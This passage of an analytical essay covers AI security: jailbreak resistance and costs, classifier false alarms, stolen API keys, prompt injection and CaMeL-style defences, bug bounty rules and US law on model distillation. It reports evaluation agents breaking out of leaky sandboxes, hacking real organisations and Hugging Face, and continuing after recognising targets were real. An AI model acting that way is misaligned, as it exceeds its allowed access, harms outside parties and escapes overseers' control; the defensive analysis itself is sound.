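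No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Participants in the bounty programme had not found one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Such tests show roughly how hard a bypass is for the people who attempt it, but they can't show that no bypass exists.

### Tests by outsiders

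The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested safeguards from many developers and found weaknesses in every system, although it also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said that the time needed to jailbreak a model had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, and that open models were 15 times easier to compromise.

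Protection can also vary greatly within one model. Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Developers choose where to put their effort, so strong protection against biological misuse is very little evidence of protection against fraud or stalking. Davies also found that a model's general ability was only weakly related to its resistance to jailbreaks, so developers can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

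Attackers have made progress too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a method needs an expert only once and software can then repeat it, the hours spent on the first jailbreak overstate the time needed for later ones.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them. Testers looked for jailbreaks that reliably produced help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, they found none costing less than an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed to resist such jailbreaks, and costs across the four models differed by more than a factor of 100.

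A criminal with a smaller budget might still break the two best models, because the estimate covers only the attacks that FAR.AI tried, and another person may know a cheaper one. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, somebody has found a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. A price is still more useful than a pass or fail, because $14,000 might deter a bored teenager but would be a minor expense for an intelligence service.

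### False alarms among ten million requests

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so less than 1 per cent of its flags are correct.

Most flags in this example are wrong, even though both error rates are low, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to 1. Halving the false alarm rate to 0.05 per cent would raise the share of correct flags only to about 1.9 per cent. Catching all 100 harmful requests would hardly change that share.

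How much this matters depends on what the provider does with a flag. If it only refuses to answer, it inconveniences 10,000 people in 10 million, which may be acceptable to stop 95 dangerous replies. If it closes accounts or informs the police after a single flag, it will wrong about a hundred customers for every harmful request it acts on. Having people check every flag at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

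A second check can help if its mistakes differ from the first's. Suppose it keeps 95 per cent of the correct flags and removes 99 per cent of the false ones. That leaves about 90 correct flags and 100 false ones, so nearly half are correct. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, and that combining them worked better than using either alone.

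False alarms don't fall evenly on customers. The researchers noticed that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the comparison classifiers did. A toxicologist may therefore trigger several false alarms in a week, while most customers never trigger one. A provider that bans accounts only after three flags would wrongly ban fewer ordinary customers, but it might still ban many of the people with the best reasons to ask.

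### Vetted access and stolen identities

When a provider can't tell from a question whether the sender is a toxicologist or a poisoner, it can check who the sender is. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that make DNA to order and have to screen customers' requests. In computer security, Anthropic limited its Mythos models to selected organisations in 2026. A hospital's security team could then use a model to check its network for weaknesses without the provider offering that service to everyone.

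The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also found that models could be much better than experts at working out why an experiment failed. Vaccine researchers would value help with both tasks, which is a reason to relax some biology filters for vetted laboratories.

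Anthropic reported no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or Fable between December 2025 and August 2026, while criminals and spies misused its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable was on general sale for part of that period, so vetting customers can't explain why no misuse of it was reported. Anthropic credits safeguards that make harmful cyber work harder, but it may also have missed some activity.

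Vetting works only if the approved customer is the one who sends the requests. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals apparently connected with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole API keys for AI services. They used one key, which belonged to a legitimate customer, for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and broke into a French retail chain. In another case, a political activist used stolen keys to attack several victims.

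Criminals can collect such keys in bulk. One person in the ShinyHunters case downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there. Expiry dates and address restrictions limit the damage. But a vetted customer's key might also switch off safety filters, so a provider should arguably require stronger proof of identity from that customer than a string that anyone can copy.

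Resellers can make it much harder to notice that several harmless requests belong to the same harmful project. They may spread one attacker's questions over many accounts, or mix them with hundreds of other people's questions in one account.

A provider that has agreed not to store a customer's prompts and replies may lack the records to connect related questions. It can't later reread the conversation, run an improved classifier on it, or compare a question asked on Monday with another asked on Thursday. The provider could still count how often a customer's requests are flagged without keeping the text. That would reveal repeated attempts to get past a filter, but not a series of questions that never triggered one.

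### What fine-tuning adds

A customer may be able to use a fine-tuning endpoint to train their own version of the model to stop refusing requests. The change affects every later request, so the customer no longer needs a jailbreak in each prompt. A provider that looks only for suspicious prompts may then miss the misuse, because the customer can ask plainly for what they want.

When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI was still planning to offer fine-tuning for GPT-3. He suggested that developers vet proposed changes before making them. Vetting helps with openly harmful training data, but examples that look harmless individually may have a harmful effect together, so the provider also needs to test the resulting model.

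Filters outside the model survive fine-tuning better than the model's own refusals, since the customer can't retrain them. But a probe like the one in Anthropic's final system reads the model's internal calculations, which fine-tuning changes. If the probe became less sensitive, it might fail to send dangerous exchanges to the larger classifier. A provider could guard against this by retesting the probe on each customer's version, or by running the larger classifier on all of that customer's traffic, which would cost more.

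Fine-tuning through an API still gives the customer less power than downloading the weights, because the provider keeps the fine-tuned model. The provider can test that model on questions the original refused and delete it if it answers them.

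## Whether the interface contains the model

A model that runs only on its provider's servers can still affect other people's computers through its replies. An API limits what callers can do to the model, but the effects of a reply depend on how the caller uses it.

In the simplest version of the travel assistant, the model recommends a hotel to the traveller. The advice may be bad, but nothing happens until a person acts on it. In a second version, the model writes a database query and the company's program runs it without anyone reading it first. The query can delete bookings if the program's database account has permission to do so. In a third version, the assistant is an agent, and a program called a harness passes the model's requests to tools such as a mailbox and a payment service, sends the results back to the model, and repeats this until the task is finished. The harness also holds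 the passwords and keys that the tools require.

| Arrangement | What carries out the action | What could refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the text | The person | The person |
| A customer's program executes the text | The program and the database | The program's own checks, or the database's permissions |
| An agent has tools and credentials | The harness and the service it calls | The harness, the service, or the network between them |

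Much the same traffic passes through the provider's gateway in all three cases. The gateway's output filter can block a reply that looks dangerous, but "cancel booking 4417" doesn't look dangerous, and the filter can't easily determine whether the traveller asked for it. The outside service also has little basis for rejecting the request, because the harness presents valid credentials. Most of the containment therefore has to come from the harness and the permissions and network around it. The customer usually sets these up, but a developer that tests its own model as an agent has to do so itself.

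### Two sets of tests that reached real companies

Developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving an agent a computer in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and asking it to break into a practice target. They switch off the filters that would block such work for customers, to see what the model can do without them. The sandbox then has to keep the agent away from computers outside it.

After OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own agents in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. All six runs used test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside company that helps run such evaluations. Anthropic and Irregular believed that the machines had no internet access, and the prompt told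 Claude so, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude therefore had no barrier to break. The statement in the prompt probably made matters worse, because Claude took the real systems it found to be part of the exercise.

The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its targets were real in all four of its runs and carried on, reaching a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, convinced itself otherwise, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases, but they do show that a developer can't rely on the model's judgement as the barrier. Claude did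 not copy itself out of Anthropic's control in any of these runs.

Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists its changes, including a classifier that checks for sandbox escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks its partners to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to monitor the runs live. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model's own API. Prompts should now state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts that may turn out to be false.

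OpenAI's sandboxes blocked direct internet access, but OpenAI let agents install software through Artifactory, an internally hosted package store that could download from the internet. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to make it send requests on their behalf, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The store became a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, because it used its own internet access for agents that had none. OpenAI had also meant most of the agents to work separately, but they left one another messages in the store. At first they could do this without exploiting a flaw, because OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the store.

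The agents were looking for solutions to their test and guessed that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, might have them. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's August technical report.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the evaluation but advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised store offline after an outage in early July, rebuilt it, and resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The monitors OpenAI uses to read agents' reasoning in much of its other work did not cover these tests. OpenAI says its current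 monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it improved those monitors with this incident in mind.

OpenAI has removed Artifactory from that research environment. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and around the whole cluster. It also bars these workloads from indirect internet access, apart from a cached service for some tasks, and is adding controls to stop them from changing their own network limits. Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the agents' takeover of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July.

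### Prompt injection and SQL injection

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic had tricked these agents. In a prompt injection, an outsider tricks a model by putting text where the model will read it. The model follows the text as an instruction, although its author had no right to give one. For example, a hotel's web page might contain a hidden instruction for any AI assistant to email the traveller's passport details to a certain address. The hotel needs no access of its own, because the assistant can already read the details and send email.

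Programmers often compare this to SQL injection, an old attack on databases that take commands in the language SQL. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed as a name. If the visitor types something that continues the command, the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the website sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the name separately. The database then treats the name as data, whatever it contains.

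In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison is dangerous because no such repair exists for language models. A database treats commands and data differently, but a model reads a system prompt and a traveller's message as one sequence of tokens. Training, labels and filters make an attack less likely to work, but they don't make the model enforce the distinction between commands and data. David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, whereas Hardy could repair a confused deputy by giving it the right tickets.

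He therefore advises developers to assume that anyone whose text the model reads can use the model's tools, and to limit those tools with ordinary software. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model. He likes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, an assistant that has read a hotel's page could do only what the hotel could do, so it couldn't pay with the traveller's card. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly traded capability for security in 2025 with a set of designs that deliberately stop agents from taking on arbitrary tasks, as Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

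### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is less drastic. It tracks where each piece of data came from, so an agent can read untrusted text without losing all its capabilities. It builds on a design from Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), in which one model plans and never reads untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

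Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through a small task. A user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. The planning model sees only this request, and turns it into a short program along these lines:

```
message = read_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's address?", message)
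send_email(to=address, text="We are meeting tomorrow")
```

An interpreter, an ordinary program outside both models, runs this line by line. It fetches the email and labels it with its source and who may read it. It then gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter labels it as coming from an untrusted source too. Before running the last line, the interpreter applies the rule for sending email, which requires a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is already trusted under the user's policy, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user to approve sending it.

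Suppose an attacker wrote the email and included an order to forward the whole inbox. The order may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tools, and the program has no step that forwards anything. A cleverer attacker would get the quarantined model to give the attacker's address as Bob's. This works against Willison's original design, because the planned step would send the message to the attacker. CaMeL's rule catches it because the address is unfamiliar and its label shows it came from the email. The labels can also protect secrets. If the program attached a salary file that only the user may read, a rule could block sending it to anyone else.

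The interpreter is a reference monitor for the model's actions. It checks every tool call, and nothing written in an email can change the checks. Its rules can be exact because it only has to look up an address and read a label, not decide whether a text looks malicious.

### Security results and lost usefulness

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office, messaging and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints CaMeL's original results for two models.

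| Tasks | Completed with Gemini 2.5 Pro (per cent) | Completed with o4-mini (per cent) | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8 | 62.5 | 1 of 288 |
| Office work | 53.8 | 81.4 | 0 of 1,148 |
| Messaging | 48.6 | 68.6 | 0 of 210 |
| Travel | 1.4 | 74.3 | 0 of 280 |

Only one attack in 1,926 succeeded. The share of tasks completed varies much more, and the choice of model doesn't fully explain that variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed nearly all the travel tasks in CaMeL but completed 64 per cent of them in the rival system that the same paper presents.

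Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated the effect of splitting the work between a planner and a reader model from the effect of the rules on tool calls. They reran CaMeL's banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and with Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5. Without attacks, GPT-5.2 completed 67 per cent of the tasks and MiMo-v2.5 completed 71 per cent with the rules off, and each completed 37.5 per cent with the rules on. Among the attacked runs that finished, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the rules and none of 588 with them. The split between planner and reader therefore gave most of the protection, and the rules stopped the remaining attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

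These percentages are rough because they come from 16 tasks run three times each. Garby and colleagues also have a competing system. *SecureClaw* (2026), by another group with a competing system, reports much the same tradeoff. In its tests, an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59 and let a few attacks through.

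The rules block so many tasks because useful work sometimes requires acting on untrusted data. If a user asks a banking assistant to pay the bill in a file, the amount and account number come from the file. A rule that accepts only trusted account numbers will block the payment. A genuine bill and a forged one carry the same label, so the interpreter has to treat them alike. CaMeL's designers put this case outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues' system lets the planning model approve such data in advance, which allows some of the blocked tasks to be completed. Two of 1,296 attacks on the system succeeded, both by replacing the contents of a payment file.

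CaMeL can instead ask the user to approve each doubtful step. Its designers concede that users who see too many requests may start approving everything, and that someone has to write and update the rules.

### Gaps in CaMeL's protection

Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be small enough that people could be sure it was correct. CaMeL's interpreter is far easier to inspect than a model, but Garby and colleagues found mistakes in how the interpreter tracks data. For example, inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text could make the value count as trusted.

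They also found a subtler leak. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only on a branch that depends on a secret bank balance. If the program skips that branch, the interpreter never labels the variable as secret, even though its value reveals something about the balance. An attacker can't easily get such a program written, because the planning model doesn't read the attacker's text. But CaMeL's tracking has not been proven sound, and its designers have called formal treatment crucial future work. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved a form of noninterference for it.

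CaMeL's rules examine one tool call at a time. They cannot enforce a requirement that a security agent resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes, because no single call breaks that requirement. CaMeL can require approval before a computer is disconnected, but it checks for that approval only when the plan reaches that step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extension that checks the whole plan before any tool runs and has the planning model repair the plan if the check fails. The check simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

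The protection can also fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL's planner and interpreter with no rules on tool calls. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. One agent read the details from a database where the researchers had planted an instruction to send them to an outside address. A coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a third agent, which sent messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step to email the details to the outside address. Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but the label marking the text as untrusted was lost when the text passed between agents.

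Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, as a parameterised query does. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. The fix made the agents less useful, though only modestly with the strongest models.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because even a correct plan depends on what the page shows. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), a CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent used. An attacker could still mislead it with a fake cookie notice, even when the researchers added checks on what it saw. An attacker who can't add a step to a plan may also use plain text to make the quarantined model write a false summary, and no label marks for the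 user which sentence is wrong.

CaMeL also trusts the user's request and the planning model's plan. If a user asks for something harmful, or the planning model chooses a harmful method by itself, the labels treat that choice as legitimate. The rules can still block a particular call, but this works best with narrow tools, such as one that sends an email or pays a bill. OpenAI's evaluation agents could have a command line, through which a program can do almost anything the machine allows. Enforcing a rule for that tool would have required working out what each command would do, so most of the blocking had to happen at the sandbox and the network.

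## What providers and courts treat as a breach

Microsoft calls a separation in Windows a security boundary only if it intends to fix violations of it. The closest equivalent for AI products is each company's bug bounty rules. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and its rules show which failures the company handles as vulnerabilities and which it sends elsewhere.

They are an imperfect guide to what the company would fix. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic pays nothing for compromises involving an insider, though it would surely act if an employee copied the weights. Offering a reward also doesn't commit a company to fixing the problem. Anthropic separately commits to addressing confirmed vulnerabilities "to the extent feasible", and OpenAI commits to fixing them "in a timely manner".

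### Six failures under four sets of rules

Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* is the most detailed scheme. The ratings below date from late 2024, and Microsoft has revised parts of the scheme since. Google started a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI has a security programme and, since March 2026, has also had a public one for safety. Anthropic's policy covers its infrastructure and code, and lists few flaws specific to AI.

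| Failure | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer reads another's data | Vulnerability, rated by the data's sensitivity | Vulnerability, up to $15,000 | Vulnerability | Vulnerability, if code or infrastructure is at fault |
| A flaw in a server exposes the weights | Vulnerability, as ordinary information disclosure | Vulnerability, as model theft | Not named, but a server flaw would qualify | Not named, but a server flaw would qualify |
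| A caller works out parameters from answers | Critical, if the model is confidential | Theft of parameters qualifies, whatever the method | Occasional rewards for research | Not named |
| The model reveals its system prompt | Out of scope | Under older rules, only if the prompt is sensitive | Not named | Not named |
| Prompt injection harms another user | Critical or Important | Judged by its effect, up to $20,000 | Safety programme | Not named |
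| The model gives a harmful answer | Content issue | Product feedback | Out of scope, with a private bounty for biology | Out of scope, with a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks |

The companies agree most about customers' data. If the travel company could open a law firm's conversations, all four would consider this a flaw to fix, and OpenAI would pay for the report. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that critical flaws in OpenAI's main products, including the API, normally earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and exceptional ones earn up to $100,000.

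Microsoft's entry for parameter recovery includes "model stealing", in which an attacker makes a functionally equivalent copy of a model using only the model's answers. A successful distiller could come close to that, so Microsoft's scheme rates as a critical vulnerability what other providers mostly handle as a breach of their terms. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* lists a top award of $8,000 for inferring hidden information from a model, compared with $30,000 for injecting code. Microsoft refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI.

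System prompts rank low almost everywhere, consistent with OWASP's advice not to treat them as secrets. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which predate its AI programme, counted prompt extraction only when the prompt contained sensitive information. 0din, an outside bounty programme started by Mozilla, offers $100 for a system prompt and $15,000 for a model's weights or architecture. Providers value hidden reasoning more. The safety programme that OpenAI (2026) announced expressly covers answers that reveal proprietary information about reasoning.

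Microsoft's rating of a prompt injection depends mainly on who is harmed. Microsoft would not pay a traveller for getting the assistant to ignore its instructions in the traveller's own conversation. If a hotel's web page makes the assistant send out that traveller's passport details, Microsoft rates the flaw Critical if no click is needed and Important if the traveller has to click on something first. Google similarly excludes prompt injection itself but pays for reports of some of its results. NDTV's *Google Is Offering Up To Rs 26 Lakh For Finding Bugs* gives the example of an injected instruction that makes Google Home unlock a door.

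This lets a company fix a prompt injection flaw by closing one route through which data can leak, even if the model will still confuse data with instructions. In May 2026, Microsoft fixed three flaws in its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave each a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability. At least one could let an attacker use crafted input to expose data from outside their own account, according to *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor PointGuard AI.

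Anthropic makes a similar distinction for Claude Code, its programming assistant. It accepts ways to run a command without the user's permission as vulnerabilities, and is working on a general fix. But a user can switch on a mode in which Claude Code edits files without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic considers that the user's responsibility, not a vulnerability. The damage could be the same in both cases, but Anthropic promised a permission prompt only in the first.

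### Why harmful answers go elsewhere

OpenAI says it excludes harmful answers from its security programme because they "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". A programmer can fix a missing ownership check in an afternoon and test the fix, whereas reducing how often a model gives harmful answers about poisons may take months of research and will not eliminate them.

Google's 2024 post *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons why jailbreaks fit poorly into a bug bounty program. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person who uses it. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. And a model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so removing them all may be impossible. Google's abuse rules distinguish more generally between a vulnerability, which needs a fix, and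 an abuse risk, which often comes with a useful feature that the company should keep available while protecting it from misuse at scale.

Reports about models are also hard to verify. If a jailbreak works once in a hundred attempts, a reviewer who tries it 50 times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) likewise attributes some of the difficulty of classifying and fixing AI flaws to the fact that they are probabilistic. OpenAI's safety programme accepts a report of a hijacked agent only if the attack works at least half the time, which gives a reviewer who tries it five times about a 97 per cent chance of seeing it. But the threshold excludes attacks that matter. An instruction on a web page that fools one agent in ten would hijack about a thousand if ten thousand read the page.

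The objection is that "content issue" is too mild a name for some of these failures. Google's first reason is weak when the victim isn't a user. The espionage group that used Claude to rewrite malware stayed within its own sessions, but it meant to harm governments and military organisations. The difficulty over duplicates is a reason to pay differently, but it doesn't affect how dangerous a jailbreak is. The third reason is stronger, because a company can't sensibly promise to fix an unlimited number of jailbreaks. Google acknowledged that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers kept asking it to include them.

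OpenAI and Anthropic's partial answer is to pay for failures defined narrowly enough to test. OpenAI (2026) runs a private programme that offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set biology challenge. That is more than the usual maximum, before bonuses, for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, and well above the $7,500 limit that SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports for the public safety programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* similarly pays for universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers. Neither company treats harmful answers in these areas as minor. For most other subjects, such as fraud, people can report a reliable jailbreak but can't count on a reward or a fix.

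### Is breaking the terms of use unauthorised access?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Providers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. Whether breaking those terms is also a crime depends largely on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision.

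Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He used his own valid login, though his department allowed such searches only for police work. The US Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had not violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It held that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Van Buren was allowed to access the record, so his reason for doing so made no difference. The Court called this test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". It worried that the government's wider reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer against company policy.

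A paying customer who trains a rival model on the answers is in much the same position as Van Buren, because the customer has permission to access the system but breaks a rule about the purpose of that access. However, the Court left open in a footnote whether only technical barriers count as limits on access, or whether contracts and policies can too. A provider could argue that some of its terms, such as a ban on customers from a particular country, limit who may have access, and that they count even if the software fails to enforce them.

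In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the data company hiQ had kept copying public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. In a preliminary ruling in 2022, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act probably didn't apply, because pages open to anyone have no access restriction to bypass. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors set up false profiles. The case ended with an agreed judgment of $500,000 against hiQ.

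A model API does have a gate, since every request needs a key. That makes an older Ninth Circuit case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), closer to the distillation campaigns. Power Ventures entered Facebook through the accounts of consenting users. Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, and Power Ventures switched to new ones. The court held that continuing after the letter was access without authorisation, although breaking the terms of use alone would not have been enough. A developer that opens new accounts under false names after a ban looks more like Power Ventures than like Van Buren. The developer could reply that the provider's software let each new account in.

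A failed control, a broken contract and a broken law are therefore separate findings. The last column below applies these decisions to cases that courts have mostly not ruled on.

| Event | Technical control | Contract or rule of use | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Buren sells a database search | Accepts a valid login | He breaks his department's rule | No violation |
| hiQ copies public profiles | Leaves the pages open to anyone | hiQ breaks the user agreement | Probably no violation |
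| Researchers measure a model's hidden size with OpenAI's permission | Fails to keep the size secret | No breach | No violation |
| A thief uses a stolen API key | Accepts a valid key | The thief may have no contract to break | Probable violation |
| A customer distils a model under its own name | Allows every request | The customer breaks the terms | Probably no violation, but unsettled |
| A developer buys records of other people's conversations | Never deals with the developer | The developer may have no contract to break | No access by the developer |

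The last case leaves a serious gap for providers. In *Learning or Extraction?*, Tiwari (2026) calls contract the most direct tool against distillation today, but points out that it binds only the customer who accepted the terms. Anthropic says SenseTime trained on conversations bought from data vendors. If so, SenseTime may have broken no agreement with Anthropic, even if the vendors did.

Bounty rules also affect the legal position of people who look for flaws. OpenAI's security policy expressly authorises testing that follows its rules, which makes it hard to call the tester's access unauthorised. OpenAI gives jailbreak research the same legal protection, although its security bounty programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks. Anthropic promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith, but reserves the right to decide whether they did.

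### Trade secrets and copied answers

American trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, provided the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Model weights on a guarded server easily meet that definition. The owner must also show that someone acquired or used the secret wrongfully, for instance by "improper means". The federal statute counts theft and misrepresentation as improper but expressly excludes reverse engineering, which means working backwards from a product to find out how it was made.

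Calculating a model's final layer from its logits sounds much like reverse engineering. A provider might argue that reverse engineers normally take apart something they have bought, whereas an API customer never holds the model. It might also call false names on the accounts misrepresentation. Distillation is even harder to treat as a breach, because the model's answers aren't secret from the customer who requested them.

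According to Tiwari, *Compulife v. Newman* gives providers their best argument. The defendants hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from Compulife's public website, and built a competing service. Although anyone could request a single quote, the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret, and that using a bot to collect more than people feasibly could by hand might be improper. In 2024 it affirmed that the scraping had been improper, and repeated that conduct can be improper without being independently unlawful.

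Like the scrapers who took Compulife's quotes, distillers automatically collect what nobody could collect by hand. But the scrapers reproduced part of the database that the quotes came from, whereas a model's answers don't contain its weights. API customers also have the provider's permission to send automated requests, often in large numbers. Tiwari considers it an open question whether extraction within a provider's express permission can ever be improper.

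In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in a federal court in Massachusetts for theft of trade secrets, computer misuse and breach of contract. It alleged that a Pathway founder had used someone else's medical identification number to get in, then sent prompts designed to make the model reveal its system prompt. Doximity, an online network for doctors that OpenEvidence had also sued, bought Pathway that August, before the court had decided whether the system prompt was a trade secret. The complaint is one side's account and sets no precedent.

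For its trade secret claim, OpenEvidence would have had to show that it took reasonable measures to keep its system prompt secret. That might have been hard if it relied on the model to protect the prompt, because researchers had shown by 2023 that simple requests could extract most system prompts. The allegation that the founder used a false identity to gain access would have helped OpenEvidence, because it doesn't depend on how well the model resists such requests.

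Copyright gives providers less protection. Tiwari notes that American courts require a human author, so a model's answers generally have no copyright for a distiller to infringe. A federal appeals court confirmed this requirement in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

### Bills on distillation

In April 2026 the Trump administration promised to crack down on foreign companies that exploit American models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026). The same month, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. A draft would require officials to name the Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models by "improper" querying, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by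 Chinese firms*. The government would then have to consider putting them on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist or using emergency economic powers against them. The bill was then awaiting discussion in the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

Sanctions would avoid most of the difficulties in the court cases. The government could penalise a company without proving to a court that the company had hacked a computer or stolen a trade secret, and perhaps without any contract between the company and the provider. That makes the definition of "improper" important. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) repeats a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Chinese models, including one of Moonshot's, to generate early training data. If so, a ban on all training with answers from other companies'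 models could catch American developers too. Tiwari wants Congress to write a narrow rule based on the method and scale of extraction.

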